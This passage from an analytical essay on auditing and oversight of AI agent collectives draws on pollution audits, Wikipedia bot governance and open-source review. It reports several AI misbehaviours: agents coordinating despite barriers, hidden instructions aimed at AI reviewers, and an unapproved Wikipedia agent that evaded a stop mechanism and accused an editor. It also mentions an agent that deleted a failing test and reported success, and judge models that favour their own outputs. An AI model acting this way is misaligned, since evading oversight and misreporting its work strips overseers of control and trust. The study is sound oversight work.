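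A software barrier can still have gaps. According to one description in Waites's paper, the Critic can open feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, so it may learn something about the sources from them. The Critic also receives only drafts that the Corroborator has passed, so it could infer that the sources support them. An access rule also can't remove what the base model learned in training. An agent that can run its own code might find a way around the barrier. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

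### Did the barriers make the writing better?

The system took on 474 writing tasks in early 2026 and completed 69% of them, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. The Corroborator reviewed 733 drafts and classed 381, or 52%, as "fabricated". The label covers any draft with at least one claim that the sources don't support, so a draft can get it for overgeneralising from a real example.

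Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign that the Corroborator exercised real quality control, but tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a similar split. The paper reports no independent check of the verdicts, so we don't know how many were false acceptances or false rejections.

In 98 projects with complete reviews, scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. But the Critic itself gave those scores, and the system kept sending drafts back until one reached 85. Even if the Critic had scored at random, the last draft would usually have scored higher than the first.

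In one case, a user asked the Composer to summarise the themes of a literature review, but the source was only a search transcript with titles, names and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the Composer's first draft, which contained invented themes, and its second, which asked for clarification. The third attempt, a plain list of the papers, got 28 points from the Critic. Finally, the Composer refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85.

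Waites's claim that nobody had instructed or rewarded this refusal seems too strong, because the Composer's prompt explicitly forbade fabrication and the Critic's scores favoured the refusal. The system could also read texts about institutional design at the time, although Waites reports an earlier, similar case in which it could not read them. A more modest reading is that the checkers made the Composer follow an instruction it had first ignored, which would still be useful.

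Waites acknowledges that the study can't show that the structure caused any of these results. It had no control group, and a person supervised the work throughout. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and the system drafted its own evaluation under his direction. He proposes comparing the system with a single agent that does everything, and with a version that only tells the Critic not to look at the sources. The second comparison would show whether the software barrier matters. Both comparisons would need drafts with known errors to be convincing, so that researchers didn't have to rely on the system's own verdicts.

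### Constitutions on a blockchain

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a whole constitution for agents that belong to different owners. The agents would propose rules for their shared work and vote on them. Conventional software would make sure that the work followed the rules, and people would settle disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehaved. The rules would be *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite), and anyone could read them. Agents could decide which work to do, but not change how the system evaluates them.

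The April 2026 version of the paper sets out detailed plans for experiments with up to 1,000 agents, including what results would refute each hypothesis, but reports no results from them. The only completed trials are pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. The central claim, that a collective will act as people intend if each owner answers for their own agents, is therefore still a prediction.

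Ruan and Zhang say where the design could fail. It needs at least one honest branch. It also relies on the "clerk" agents that run the votes and turn approved proposals into code, and a dishonest clerk could do a lot of damage. For some valuable tasks, several agents would do the same work so their results could be compared. Ruan and Zhang warn that if these agents all share one base model, their errors may be almost perfectly correlated. The formal separation between agents therefore depends on using different models.

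*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, NetX. It also separates legislation, execution and adjudication, but does so across a whole economy of agents, with more than sixty specialised institutions and its own digital token. The main illustration is a case study of how the design would handle a cross-border financial settlement. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation and so has an interest in the proposal's success.

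A constitution of this kind can also fail without anyone breaking its rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also proposes separating powers, with AI agents suggesting actions and a fixed program deciding whether the rules allow them. An attacker would need to compromise two people's identities to change those rules. But an agent can get a wrong verdict just by giving the program false information. If agents may pay up to 1,000 euros without human approval, an agent that reports a payment of 9,000 euros as 900 will get permission. To prevent this, someone other than the agent has to supply the figure or check it against the invoice.

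## What makes an auditor report honestly?

In an *audit*, someone who did not make a record checks it against evidence. If a payment agent reports spending 900 euros, an auditor can look at the invoice or ask the bank. The auditor also has to report what happened, and often has reasons not to.

When an auditor doesn't report honestly, the usual reason is money. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a problem may lose the client. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved accounts in which the energy company Enron hid much of its debt. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. These fees gave Andersen a reason to be lenient, though they don't prove that it was. Enron collapsed in late 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

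Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the American financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

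### The same firms, honest and dishonest

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

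The experiment covered 473 plants. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
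- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of these plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. It looks as if auditors made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

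The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5% of readings false. But under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When working under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. So the improvement came from firms reporting more honestly under the new terms, rather than from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

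The plants changed too. About six months after the last audits, those under the new system had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mainly because they put less into the water. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to cost them something. (The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.)

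The plants got all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. And random assignment won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

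This reasoning seems right, but it means that someone who copies only one part has no grounds to expect an 80% improvement. Two years is also a short trial, and the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors, in which case they would need to be checked too.

### What auditors don't look at

An honest auditor can still miss a lot. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Government auditors, whom the villages neither chose nor paid, normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told before construction began that they were certain to be audited.

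To find out how much money disappeared, Olken had engineers dig holes in the finished roads and measure the sand, rock and gravel. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, 27.7% of the money for the roads was missing in villages without the extra audits, and 19.2% in villages that expected one. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. One analysis of the roads alone gives a drop of less than 5 percentage points, but every analysis that includes the culverts and walls built alongside them gives about 9.

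The prospect of an audit seems to have been enough. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because theft was hard to prove. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts or a contract awarded without proper bids. This is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. The villages reported roughly the true prices of materials and exaggerated the quantities. An auditor can check the price of gravel with a phone call, but has to dig up the road to measure how much is there.

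Audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to officials' relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Officials may have switched from one way of profiting from the project to another. Even when auditors found a problem, prosecution was unlikely. The audits worked best in villages where the head faced an election within two years, and only about 6% of the money went missing there.

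An AI agent's log of its own actions is like a village's receipts. An auditor that reads only the log can tell whether the agent recorded an approval for each payment, but not whether the goods arrived. To check that, it needs the bank's records or the warehouse's stock count. Operators should also expect problems to move to whatever the auditor doesn't examine. For example, if an auditor checks every payment over 1,000 euros, payments just under that amount are worth checking too.

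### An auditor with no fee to lose

An AI auditor can have a conflict of interest even though it doesn't earn a fee. The fee mattered in Gujarat because it gave the plants power over the reports, and the members an AI auditor checks can also have power over it if they can appoint, instruct or alter it. An *external check* is a check by someone whom the checked members cannot appoint, pay, instruct or alter.

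An AI auditor's training might make it lenient. If people rated its reports during training and preferred to hear that their work was fine, it will have learned to tell them that. Rewarding an auditor for every fault it finds causes the opposite problem, as with Kenton and colleagues' critics, which learned not to concede. The bonus for auditors in Gujarat avoided both problems because it rewarded agreement with an independent measurement rather than the number of violations they reported.

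An operator can also end up with a lenient auditor through the way it selects one. Suppose a company tries five models as auditors of its coding agents and keeps the one that delays the fewest releases. Even if none of the models adjusts its reports to be kept, and even if the company sincerely believes the other four were too fussy, it ends up with a lenient auditor, much as a plant in Gujarat did by shopping around for an auditor. Rewriting one auditor's instructions until the complaints stop has the same effect.

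An auditor's instructions affect what it reports, even when nobody is shopping for a favorable auditor. An auditor told to report only problems serious enough to stop a release will pass more work than an auditor told to list every departure from the rules. The audited agent can sometimes add its own instructions, for instance by hiding them in a code comment. Two of the papers at Agents4Science contained hidden instructions in much the same way.

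An operator can fix most of this by letting someone else choose the auditor, write its instructions and decide what evidence it sees. But the auditor may still favour work by its own base model or a related one.

### Do models favour their own work?

It is hard to tell whether a model is biased toward its own work, because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that researchers can find bias where there is none if they compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' without measuring the quality of the answers.

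Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this by comparing different judges of the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the measure of bias is

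$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that the answer gets from the model that wrote it and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is its average rank from the other seven. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author puts it third, $D$ is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the bias is not limited to old or weak models. When the models judged simulated conversations with patients instead of single answers, the average was lower, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

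However, Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with other models, not with doctors. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and give high ranks to other answers that do the same. It would appear to favour its own answers even if it couldn't identify them, and even if it was right about the drug. But if it is wrong about the drug, a model used as an auditor will approve its own mistake, whether the cause is favouritism or a correlated error.

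The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding the author's name can only help if the author's identity affects the judge's rating. In this study, revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller, by about 0.09 places. But a judge may recognise its own work without a name. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were theirs. On coding tasks, self-preference measured 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own, where 1 means no preference. These judges were marking work against a list of specific criteria, so giving an auditor a checklist doesn't necessarily solve the problem either.

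Models can also favour other models in their own family. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), models from four families compared pairs of responses, but never judged their own. On average, a response got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges, and the gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points depending on the family. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, but the simpler comparison that *Play Favorites* warns about made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better responses.

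Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the analysis accounted for this, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. The judges were also old models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and their sensitivity to order was a worse fault than their family bias. They picked a different winner 55% of the time when the order of two responses was swapped.

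Not all models favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that on one set of questions, judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90%, so some scored their own answers lower than other judges did. An operator therefore can't assume that a particular model favours itself, or correct every model's scores by the same amount.

These studies mostly measure rankings and preferences, while an auditor usually has to decide whether a single record is right. We can't infer from a bias of 1.22 places how many false records an auditor would accept. I expect the bias to matter most when the auditor has to judge quality, and least when it can count the money.

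### Could the Gujarat system work for AI auditors?

AI collectives could easily copy random assignment. Software could draw an auditor for each job from a pool of models by different developers, so that neither the audited agents nor their operator could choose a lenient one. This would also reduce family bias, which Awuni and colleagues found gave an average lift of 6.7 points. Drawing equally from four families would cut this to about 1.7 points, and excluding the agent's own family would remove it.

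Another option is to have several models judge everything together. In 18.5% of comparisons in the same study, other panels reached a different outcome from a panel that represented all model families equally. The choice of judges therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the balanced panel was right more often.

An operator could check the auditors themselves by planting errors in the records they examine and counting how many they miss. It should also include records known to be sound, to measure how often the auditors wrongly reject them. A reliable estimate takes many planted errors. If an auditor finds 40 out of 50, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. AI auditors can work through hundreds of planted errors cheaply, as Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers did with 357.

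Planted errors only test for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and an AI auditor might recognise artificial errors and treat them differently. The engineers in Gujarat avoided both problems by measuring real emissions again. An AI collective could similarly take a random sample of an auditor's real verdicts and check them by running the code, calling the supplier or asking a person to investigate. Giving the records to another copy of the auditor would take less work but be much less useful, since the copy would probably make many of the same mistakes.

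The re-checks improve auditing only if the operator uses the results to keep the more accurate auditors and replace or retrain the others.

AI could also help show which parts of the system used by Duflo and colleagues matter, since they had too few plants to test each part separately. With AI agents, researchers could test all 16 combinations of four measures: random assignment, outside control of the auditor's instructions and evidence, re-checking, and rewards for accuracy. They should use the same base model as the auditor throughout, just as the most convincing comparison in Gujarat was between reports by the same firm. They should measure the auditor's false acceptances and false rejections.

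### Audits of AI companies

Some American states have begun to regulate outside audits of AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first law that requires them. Large developers of the most powerful models will need an independent audit every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In September, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says auditors there will have to register, and may not audit their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

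In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. If companies hire and pay their own AI auditors, as they do accounting firms, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as Andersen.

These audits also examine companies, not populations of agents. An auditor might confirm that a developer follows its own safety procedures without looking at what happens when thousands of its agents, run by many different operators, work with each other.

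## How do people and bots keep Wikipedia accurate?

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most edits go live before anybody has looked at them. The site therefore depends mainly on removing bad edits quickly rather than keeping them out. Anyone can check an edit as soon as it appears.

The software makes removal cheap. It keeps the old versions of each page, along with who changed it and when. To *revert* an edit, an editor restores an earlier version, which usually takes less work than making the edit did. A vandal can spend ten minutes defacing an article and lose it all to one click. (This works because the damage is confined to the page. A payment agent's transfer also leaves a record, but undoing it requires the recipient to send the money back.)

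### Three layers and a court

Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, remove the most obvious vandalism. ClueBot NG, the best known, uses a neural network to recognise it. Next, people with semi-automatic tools watch recent changes and revert the bad ones. Ordinary editors then fix any remaining problems they happen to notice. A bot will probably catch someone who replaces an article's first paragraph with insults, but it may take a person who knows the subject to notice that someone has changed a chemist's year of birth from 1862 to 1868.

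Honest editors also revert each other. The usual advice is to make a change boldly, let anyone who objects undo it, and then discuss it on the article's talk page. If the editors keep reverting each other instead, they can ask for outside help, and an administrator can lock the page or block an account. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the Arbitration Committee as a kind of supreme court for the most complex disputes.

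*Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that the median time to correct vandalism on English Wikipedia had fallen to four minutes. But half of the vandalism lasted longer, and the median excludes vandalism that nobody had noticed.

### What happened when ClueBot NG failed?

In the first half of 2011, the bot ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the overall time to revert edits almost doubled. Editors at first reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but the bad edits were eventually removed. Geiger concludes in his summary that people took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

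Suppose, as an example of how losing one layer can have this effect, that vandals make 1,000 bad edits. The bot removes 480 of them after one minute, and people remove the other 520 after an hour on average. A bad edit therefore lasts about 32 minutes on average. Without the bot, the average is 60 minutes, even if people remove each edit as quickly as before despite having nearly twice as many to handle. All 1,000 edits are still removed, but readers are exposed to false information for almost twice as long.

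A later layer can make up for the loss of an earlier one, but only after a delay. This depends on every layer using the same record. The edits that ClueBot NG would have reverted stayed in the page histories, where human editors could find them without being told which ones they were. If a collective of AI agents passed work from one checker to the next and the first checker failed, the second might never receive the work.

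People and the bot catch different problems, which probably also helped. If the later layers had been copies of ClueBot NG, they could have replaced it during an outage but would have added little while it was running.

A scholarly review republished by HackerNoon cites the outages as an example of how the diversity of Wikipedia's bots "guarantees" its resilience. Four short outages of one bot are weak evidence for that, and they happened when plenty of people still had practice at removing vandalism. If people had left the job to the bot for ten years, they might not have caught up so well.

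### How does a bot get permission?

Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless, useful and approved, to use separate accounts, and to have responsible operators. On English Wikipedia, an operator asks the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of bot developers and other editors, for permission to run a bot for one well-defined task.

Addbot's application is a good example. Articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages, and in 2013 a central database called Wikidata made many of these links unnecessary. Adam Shoreland, who ran Addbot, asked permission for the bot to remove only links that Wikidata already had. The group approved this task, the 32nd he had proposed for the bot, within two days, and he also sought approval from Wikipedias in other languages. Over 20 days in March, Addbot made 146,614 edits to English Wikipedia to remove links that other bots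 had added.

Operators remain responsible for their bots after approval. Any editor can raise a concern about a bot, and the group that approved it can withdraw approval if the operator doesn't respond adequately. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Bots usually have to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they are removing vandalism.

ClueBot NG also has an off switch. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's page, lists its operators and links to a settings page where an administrator can turn the bot off by entering "False". The switch works only if the bot's program checks that page and follows the setting. A block is more reliable because Wikipedia's own software rejects the edits whatever the bot's program does.

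### Do the bots fight each other?

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied how often bots undid each other's work on 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The researchers interpreted this as conflict and attributed it to bot owners having no formal way to coordinate with each other.

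However, bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. A revert also isn't necessarily a disagreement, as Geiger and Halfaker showed in 2017 with the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in its title. A bot called Xqbot then updated a *redirect*, a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the current one. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. By the standard measure, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement was between the editors who changed the title.

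Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. In articles, the median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, which is a very long time if the bots were in conflict. On English Wikipedia, 93.2% of these reverts were not reverted in return, and only 1.46% were part of an exchange in which two bots reverted each other more than twice on the same article. Across all seven editions, 95.8% of the reverts in articles came from tidying up links.

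Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they may have been inclined to see its bots favourably. They also classified the reverts mostly from the short notes that bots leave with their edits, though they checked random samples by hand. I still find their reading more convincing, because the time gaps and the lack of replies support it and don't depend on the notes. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and thought the conflict had probably ended once Wikidata took over those links. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call the reverts conflict.

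There were a few real conflicts between bots. *Exploring the pages with the most reverts per page*, a data analysis notebook, describes one between Mathbot and FrescoBot over a link to the philosopher Xenocrates. Mathbot wrote the link in a longer form, FrescoBot shortened it, and Mathbot lengthened it again the next time it ran. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 41 times each in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations.

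Mathbot and FrescoBot normally worked well together, so someone who reviewed either one alone could easily have missed the problem. An operator who wants to find such clashes among AI agents would do better to look for two agents that keep changing the same item back and forth than to count overwrites alone, since most overwrites may be routine.

### What does fast rejection cost?

If a bot reverts a good edit by mistake, anyone can restore it, but the person who made it may not come back. Halfaker and colleagues studied how Wikipedia had tightened its quality control to cope with a huge influx of contributors. They concluded that the stricter system and the automated tools used to reject contributions were key causes of the fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. They also found that the community's formal rule-making processes had become resistant to change, especially change proposed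 by newer editors.

This means false rejections do more harm than in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, where each one lost a single good output. On Wikipedia, a false rejection can also lose everything the newcomer would later have written and checked. A filter that saves editors time today can leave the site with fewer editors in a few years. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*, which analyses two decades of moderation records, reports that the number of volunteer administrators has shrunk while the site has grown. It suggests that recent changes put the quality of articles first and weaken recruitment.

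An AI agent won't stop contributing over a rude message from a bot, although its operator might switch it off if too much of its work is rejected. Where people and agents work together, operators should therefore track both how many errors get through and whether the people stay.

### An agent without permission

AI-written text put a new strain on these volunteers. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia community allowed suspected AI-written articles to be deleted without the usual discussion if they showed no sign of human review. Typical signs that nobody reviewed an article are a chatbot's message to its user left in the text, or references to works that don't exist. In November, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

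In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account then said it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. It promised on its user page to take responsibility for the accuracy of its contributions. One editor posted text designed to make agents built on Claude stop, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running unapproved bot scripts, and that the agent later admitted it hadn't applied for approval.

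Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page. When an editor asked the agent there what it was for, it answered at length and named the person it said was its operator. An editor tried the stopping text again, but this time it didn't work. The agent accused that editor of harassment and incivility, and asked others to file a formal complaint. Administrators then blocked it from its talk page too. It then wrote about the dispute on its own blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent objected there to being "interrogated" about whether it was real enough to have chosen its topics.

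The editor the agent had accused found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's program between the two attempts to stop it. Like ClueBot NG's off switch, the stopping text worked only while the agent's program allowed it to, but the block kept working.

On 20 March editors went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. More and more reports to administrators had involved language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still allows editors to use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that a person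 reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. Quartz mentions a second exception, for translations by people who know the original language well enough.

### Why accept ClueBot NG and refuse TomWikiAssist?

Wikipedia had used bots since 2002, and ClueBot NG had relied on machine learning since 2010, so editors evidently don't object to automation itself. Comparing TomWikiAssist with Addbot suggests what they do object to.

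| | Addbot, 2013 | TomWikiAssist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Remove links already held in Wikidata | Write and edit articles on topics of its choice |
| Operator | Known to other editors | Named only by the agent |
| Approval | Obtained before the full run | Never requested |
| How to check an edit | Look for the link in Wikidata | Read the sources |

When a bot's task is narrow, reviewers know what they are approving. The Bot Approvals Group could judge Addbot's rule in two days because the rule covered all 146,614 edits. If the group gave an agent permission to write good articles, it would know almost nothing about what the agent would write next.

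A named operator gives editors someone to question who can also repair the program. TomWikiAssist's promise to take responsibility doesn't replace a named operator, because editors could block its account but couldn't make its operator answer for its actions. They also couldn't easily confirm who the operator was, and Wikipedia's strict rules against revealing people's identities made it awkward to try.

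The time needed for checking is probably the biggest difference. Suppose an agent writes an article with 20 references in one minute, and an editor needs five minutes to check each reference. The editor can still revert the article with one click, but needs an hour and 40 minutes to find out whether they should. Quick reverts are enough to control obvious vandalism because editors can recognise it almost immediately, but they help much less with an article that looks competent and may be wrong.

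The new rules reduce this work because an editor now needs only good reason to think that a language model wrote an article, rather than proof that the article is false. This will sometimes remove articles that are accurate, or that a person wrote in a style that looks like AI. I know of no measurement of how often either happens, but the rules seem reasonable given the small number of volunteers and the almost unlimited supply of text.

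Operators of AI collectives can use the same reasoning to decide how much freedom to allow. An agent that repairs broken links can work at high speed under a single approval, because a program can test every repair. An agent that rewrites a company's safety manual needs to work much more slowly or have many more reviewers.

Enforcing Wikipedia's ban is harder. Its rules for bots were designed mainly for programs that edit quickly and in bulk, but an AI agent can work at a human pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and connected through household internet addresses, which can make one user look like many. The account stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it. The Wikipedian worries more about agents that never announce themselves. The known cases include only agents that editors caught, so they don't show how many others are still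 editing.

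## How does open-source software catch faults and bad contributors?

Open-source projects, which let anyone read, copy and change their code, mostly check a change before accepting it, whereas Wikipedia mostly publishes an edit first and checks it afterwards. Checking first makes sense for code because a bad line can break every program that relies on it, and removing it from the project doesn't remove it from the computers that already run it.

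To propose a change to a project, a contributor copies the code, edits the copy and opens a *pull request*, which shows exactly which lines differ. Software then builds the new version and runs the project's automated tests. A *maintainer*, someone with permission to alter the official code, reads the change and may ask for revisions. A maintainer who approves the change *merges* it, and users get it with the next release. The project keeps every earlier version, so if the change breaks something, a maintainer can reverse it and publish a corrected release, though users keep the fault until they install that release.

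### Tests and forks

Automated tests give a project a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a test checks that a calendar program gives 29 days for February 2028. If a change makes the program return 28, the test fails, however respected the contributor is. Arguing can't change that result, whereas debating agents sometimes talk each other out of right answers.

But tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A contributor may also be able to change them, like the agent that deletes a failing test and then truthfully reports that all the tests passed. Changes to the tests therefore need a reviewer too.

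Contributors who can't persuade a project's maintainers can copy the whole project and continue it separately under new leadership, because open-source licences allow anyone to do so. Developers call this a *fork*. Employees who disagree with their manager can leave, but they can't copy the company. In 2014, for example, developers of the operating system OpenBSD lost confidence in the encryption library OpenSSL and started a fork called LibreSSL. Maintainers who reject good changes or take a project in an unpopular direction risk losing contributors and users to a fork.

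Forking protects people only if they know something is wrong and are free to switch. It also divides the available reviewers between two projects. AI agents could copy a shared codebase in seconds, but if their operator decides which version they all use, the copy won't limit anyone's power.

### Who was actually looking?

Open-source developers often repeat a saying that the programmer Eric Raymond coined in the 1990s: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly find almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Two famous cases suggest that the number of people who could look at the code is a poor predictor of how many do.

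The first is *Heartbleed*, a fault in OpenSSL, which encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 the project released a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. The code never checked that the stated length matched the message. Someone could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. A second developer had reviewed the feature but missed the fault, which went unnoticed for about two years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently in 2014.

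OpenSSL had a huge number of users but only one full-time developer, and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that relied on it could easily assume that someone else had checked the code, much as Sagan's guards rely on each other.

In the second case, the person who studied the code most closely was an attacker. Many versions of the Linux operating system include xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. In 2021 a contributor called Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending useful improvements, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). The next year another account complained about slow releases and pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin. By December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes alone. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a *backdoor*, a hidden way into computers that ran the software.

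*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious changes among Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils, and most of the legitimate ones are still in the code. Some of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the published release but not in the public record of changes, so even someone who read every recorded change would have missed it.

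One automated check did work. On 4 March 2024, nine days after its first release, the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. But the attacker, who by then had authority to deal with such errors, updated the files, and a new version went out five days later.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed in late March that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz. Debian, an organisation that distributes Linux, returned to an older version of xz on 28 March and didn't need permission from anyone at xz. Debian was an external check in this respect, because the attacker had no authority over it.

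The backdoor was in released versions for about a month, compared with two years for Heartbleed. That's much better, but Freund found it while measuring the code's speed, not reviewing the code. The attacker had failed to disguise the slowdown, and a faster backdoor might have reached far more machines.

### Do more searchers find more faults?

curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, is a fairer test of the saying than a neglected project, because it runs on billions of devices and its developers and outside specialists examine it constantly. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* and related posts that the current code includes work by 573 people and that they have written or rewritten each line about four times on average. Yet in June 2026, a single curl release fixed 18 *vulnerabilities*, faults that an attacker could exploit. One of them had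 been there for 25 years, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026).

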